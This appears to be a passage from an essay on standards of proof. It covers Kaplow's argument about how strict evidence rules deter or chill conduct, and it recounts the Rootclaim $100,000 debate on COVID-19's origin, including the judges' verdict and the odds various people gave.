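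Judging past conduct is harder, because people know the standard of proof before they act. A low standard deters more harmful acts, but it also deters useful ones that a court might mistake for harmful, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. For example, a doctor who fears a mistaken verdict may turn away the riskiest patients. Kaplow would therefore accept weaker evidence where the harm is extreme and easy to deter and there is little useful activity to chill, but demand very strong evidence where the harm is slight and hard to deter and the conduct is easy to confuse with something valuable.

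A stricter standard can even produce more mistaken convictions. Suppose the police investigate 100 burglaries a year, and ten of the investigations end with the conviction of an innocent person. A stricter standard might halve that rate to 5 per cent, but if burglars then felt safer and committed 300 burglaries, there would be 15 mistaken convictions. These figures are invented, and Kaplow claims only that such an increase is plausible in some settings.

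A woman who loses her case under a low standard could object to Kaplow that the court was supposed to decide what she did, and that discouraging other people is no comfort to her. Kaplow judges legal rules by their effect on everyone's well-being, so he can count her distress but not treat her complaint as decisive. He also admits that the evidence needed to set a standard this way is not readily available. Still, the tenants could ask his questions about their own rule. If the fund pays for filters because of a rumour, people may start more rumours. If a neighbour has to produce a laboratory report before anyone will listen, some who have noticed a strange taste may keep it to themselves.

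### A $100,000 debate about the origin of COVID-19

People can also hire their own judges. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf runs Rootclaim, a project that tries to answer disputed questions by giving each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio and multiplying the ratios. He has offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions, including that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors found the first cases. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, took that bet and argued that the virus passed to humans from animals. Scott Alexander described the contest in *Practically-A-Book Review* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

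The two men each staked $100,000, a large part of Miller's savings. They advertised for judges and agreed on Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, a mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In three long sessions, both sides presented their arguments and then answered questions from the judges and each other.

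Miller thought he had an 80 per cent chance of persuading a fair judge, so he put the risk that both would vote against him at 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. That was too optimistic, because it treated the votes as independent when both judges were going to watch the same debate. If he had frozen on camera, as he feared, he might have lost both votes.

Miller's main argument was about a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals. The first five officially confirmed patients sold goods there, and about half of the next 40 were connected with it. Only about one in 10,000 of the city's people worked there, so Miller thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a laboratory leak to show up there first. Wilf answered that doctors had been looking for patients with links to the market. He thought it would be a greater coincidence for a natural outbreak to begin in a city with a major coronavirus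 laboratory. His side also pointed to a feature that helps the virus infect human airways and is absent from its known close relatives.

Both judges decided for Miller. A reader of Alexander's account listed the odds that various people had calculated from the evidence. Alexander quoted the list in a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, and the odds come to roughly these:

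| Who | Odds |
|---|---|
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a laboratory leak |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Daniel Filan, another viewer | 25 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Van Treuren | 300 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Stansifer | 1,300 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Miller | 500 quintillion to 1 for a natural origin |

Miller's figure was a joke at Rootclaim's expense, and Alexander later apologised for presenting it as serious. Even without it, the table is discouraging for anyone who hopes that writing down likelihood ratios will help people agree. These people had followed the same arguments, yet Wilf's and Stansifer's estimates still differed by a factor of more than half a million.

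Wilf kept to his view, and Rootclaim published a new analysis that gave a laboratory leak a higher probability than before. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complained that he had lost because of his caution. He had made his numbers less extreme to allow for mistakes in his reasoning, and Miller had not, so he argued that judges who couldn't choose between them would settle on something closer to Miller's view. This is a reasonable warning about averaging, but it doesn't match how the judges said they decided. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence before he gave any calculation, and then doubted whether calculating was appropriate. Van Treuren also reasoned the question through without numbers and got the same answer.

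Wilf also thought Miller had won partly by being a brilliant debater, with a slide ready for every objection. He wanted any future debate to be in writing, and he offered Miller a rematch, but Miller declined. Wilf has a point, since a judge may give a side that answers everything credit for its preparation as well as its evidence. But he had chosen the format himself, and he conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world.

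Some people who watched the debate changed their minds. Alexander went from about 50 per cent to 90 per cent confident in a natural origin. *Rootclaim covid origins debate* puts the probability of a laboratory leak below 10 per cent, down from 65 to 80 before the debate. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten moved less, from about 60 per cent to between 30 and 40. People who sit through 15 hours of argument and then report their credences are probably more willing to change them than most, so these cases don't show how the public would react. A prediction market on the debate also moved, from 70 per cent for Wilf's side towards Miller's, but its traders were betting on the judges' verdict.

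The verdict decided who got the money, whether or not the judges were right about the virus. It is also some evidence about the virus's origin, because two qualified people with no stake in the answer studied the arguments for weeks and agreed. Someone who knows nothing else about the subject should give their agreement some weight, though less than two separate investigations would deserve. Alexander adds that such judges are hard to find on many subjects. In a debate about whether the Earth is flat, for example, anyone sensible has already made up their mind, and the flat-Earth side would refuse to accept them as a judge.

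Alexander and Miller later bet one or more anonymous supporters of the laboratory theory that polls of superforecasters would still favour a natural origin after two more years of evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reported in August 2026 that the forecasters had hardly changed their views. Alexander won $250,000, and Miller a similar amount. Alexander said he had been betting at least as much on people's reluctance to change their minds as on the virus. The judges' opinion decided one bet and the forecasters' opinion decided the other, so neither side had to show where the virus came from.

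That month Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the Biden White House's response to COVID-19, announced that he had moved in the opposite direction. Turley (2026) quotes him in *This is Going to Surprise Some People* as saying that he had once thought a natural outbreak almost certain, but that information he had since learned and seen made a laboratory leak more likely. Anyone who has not seen that information is in much the same position as Ben and must decide how far to trust Jha's account.
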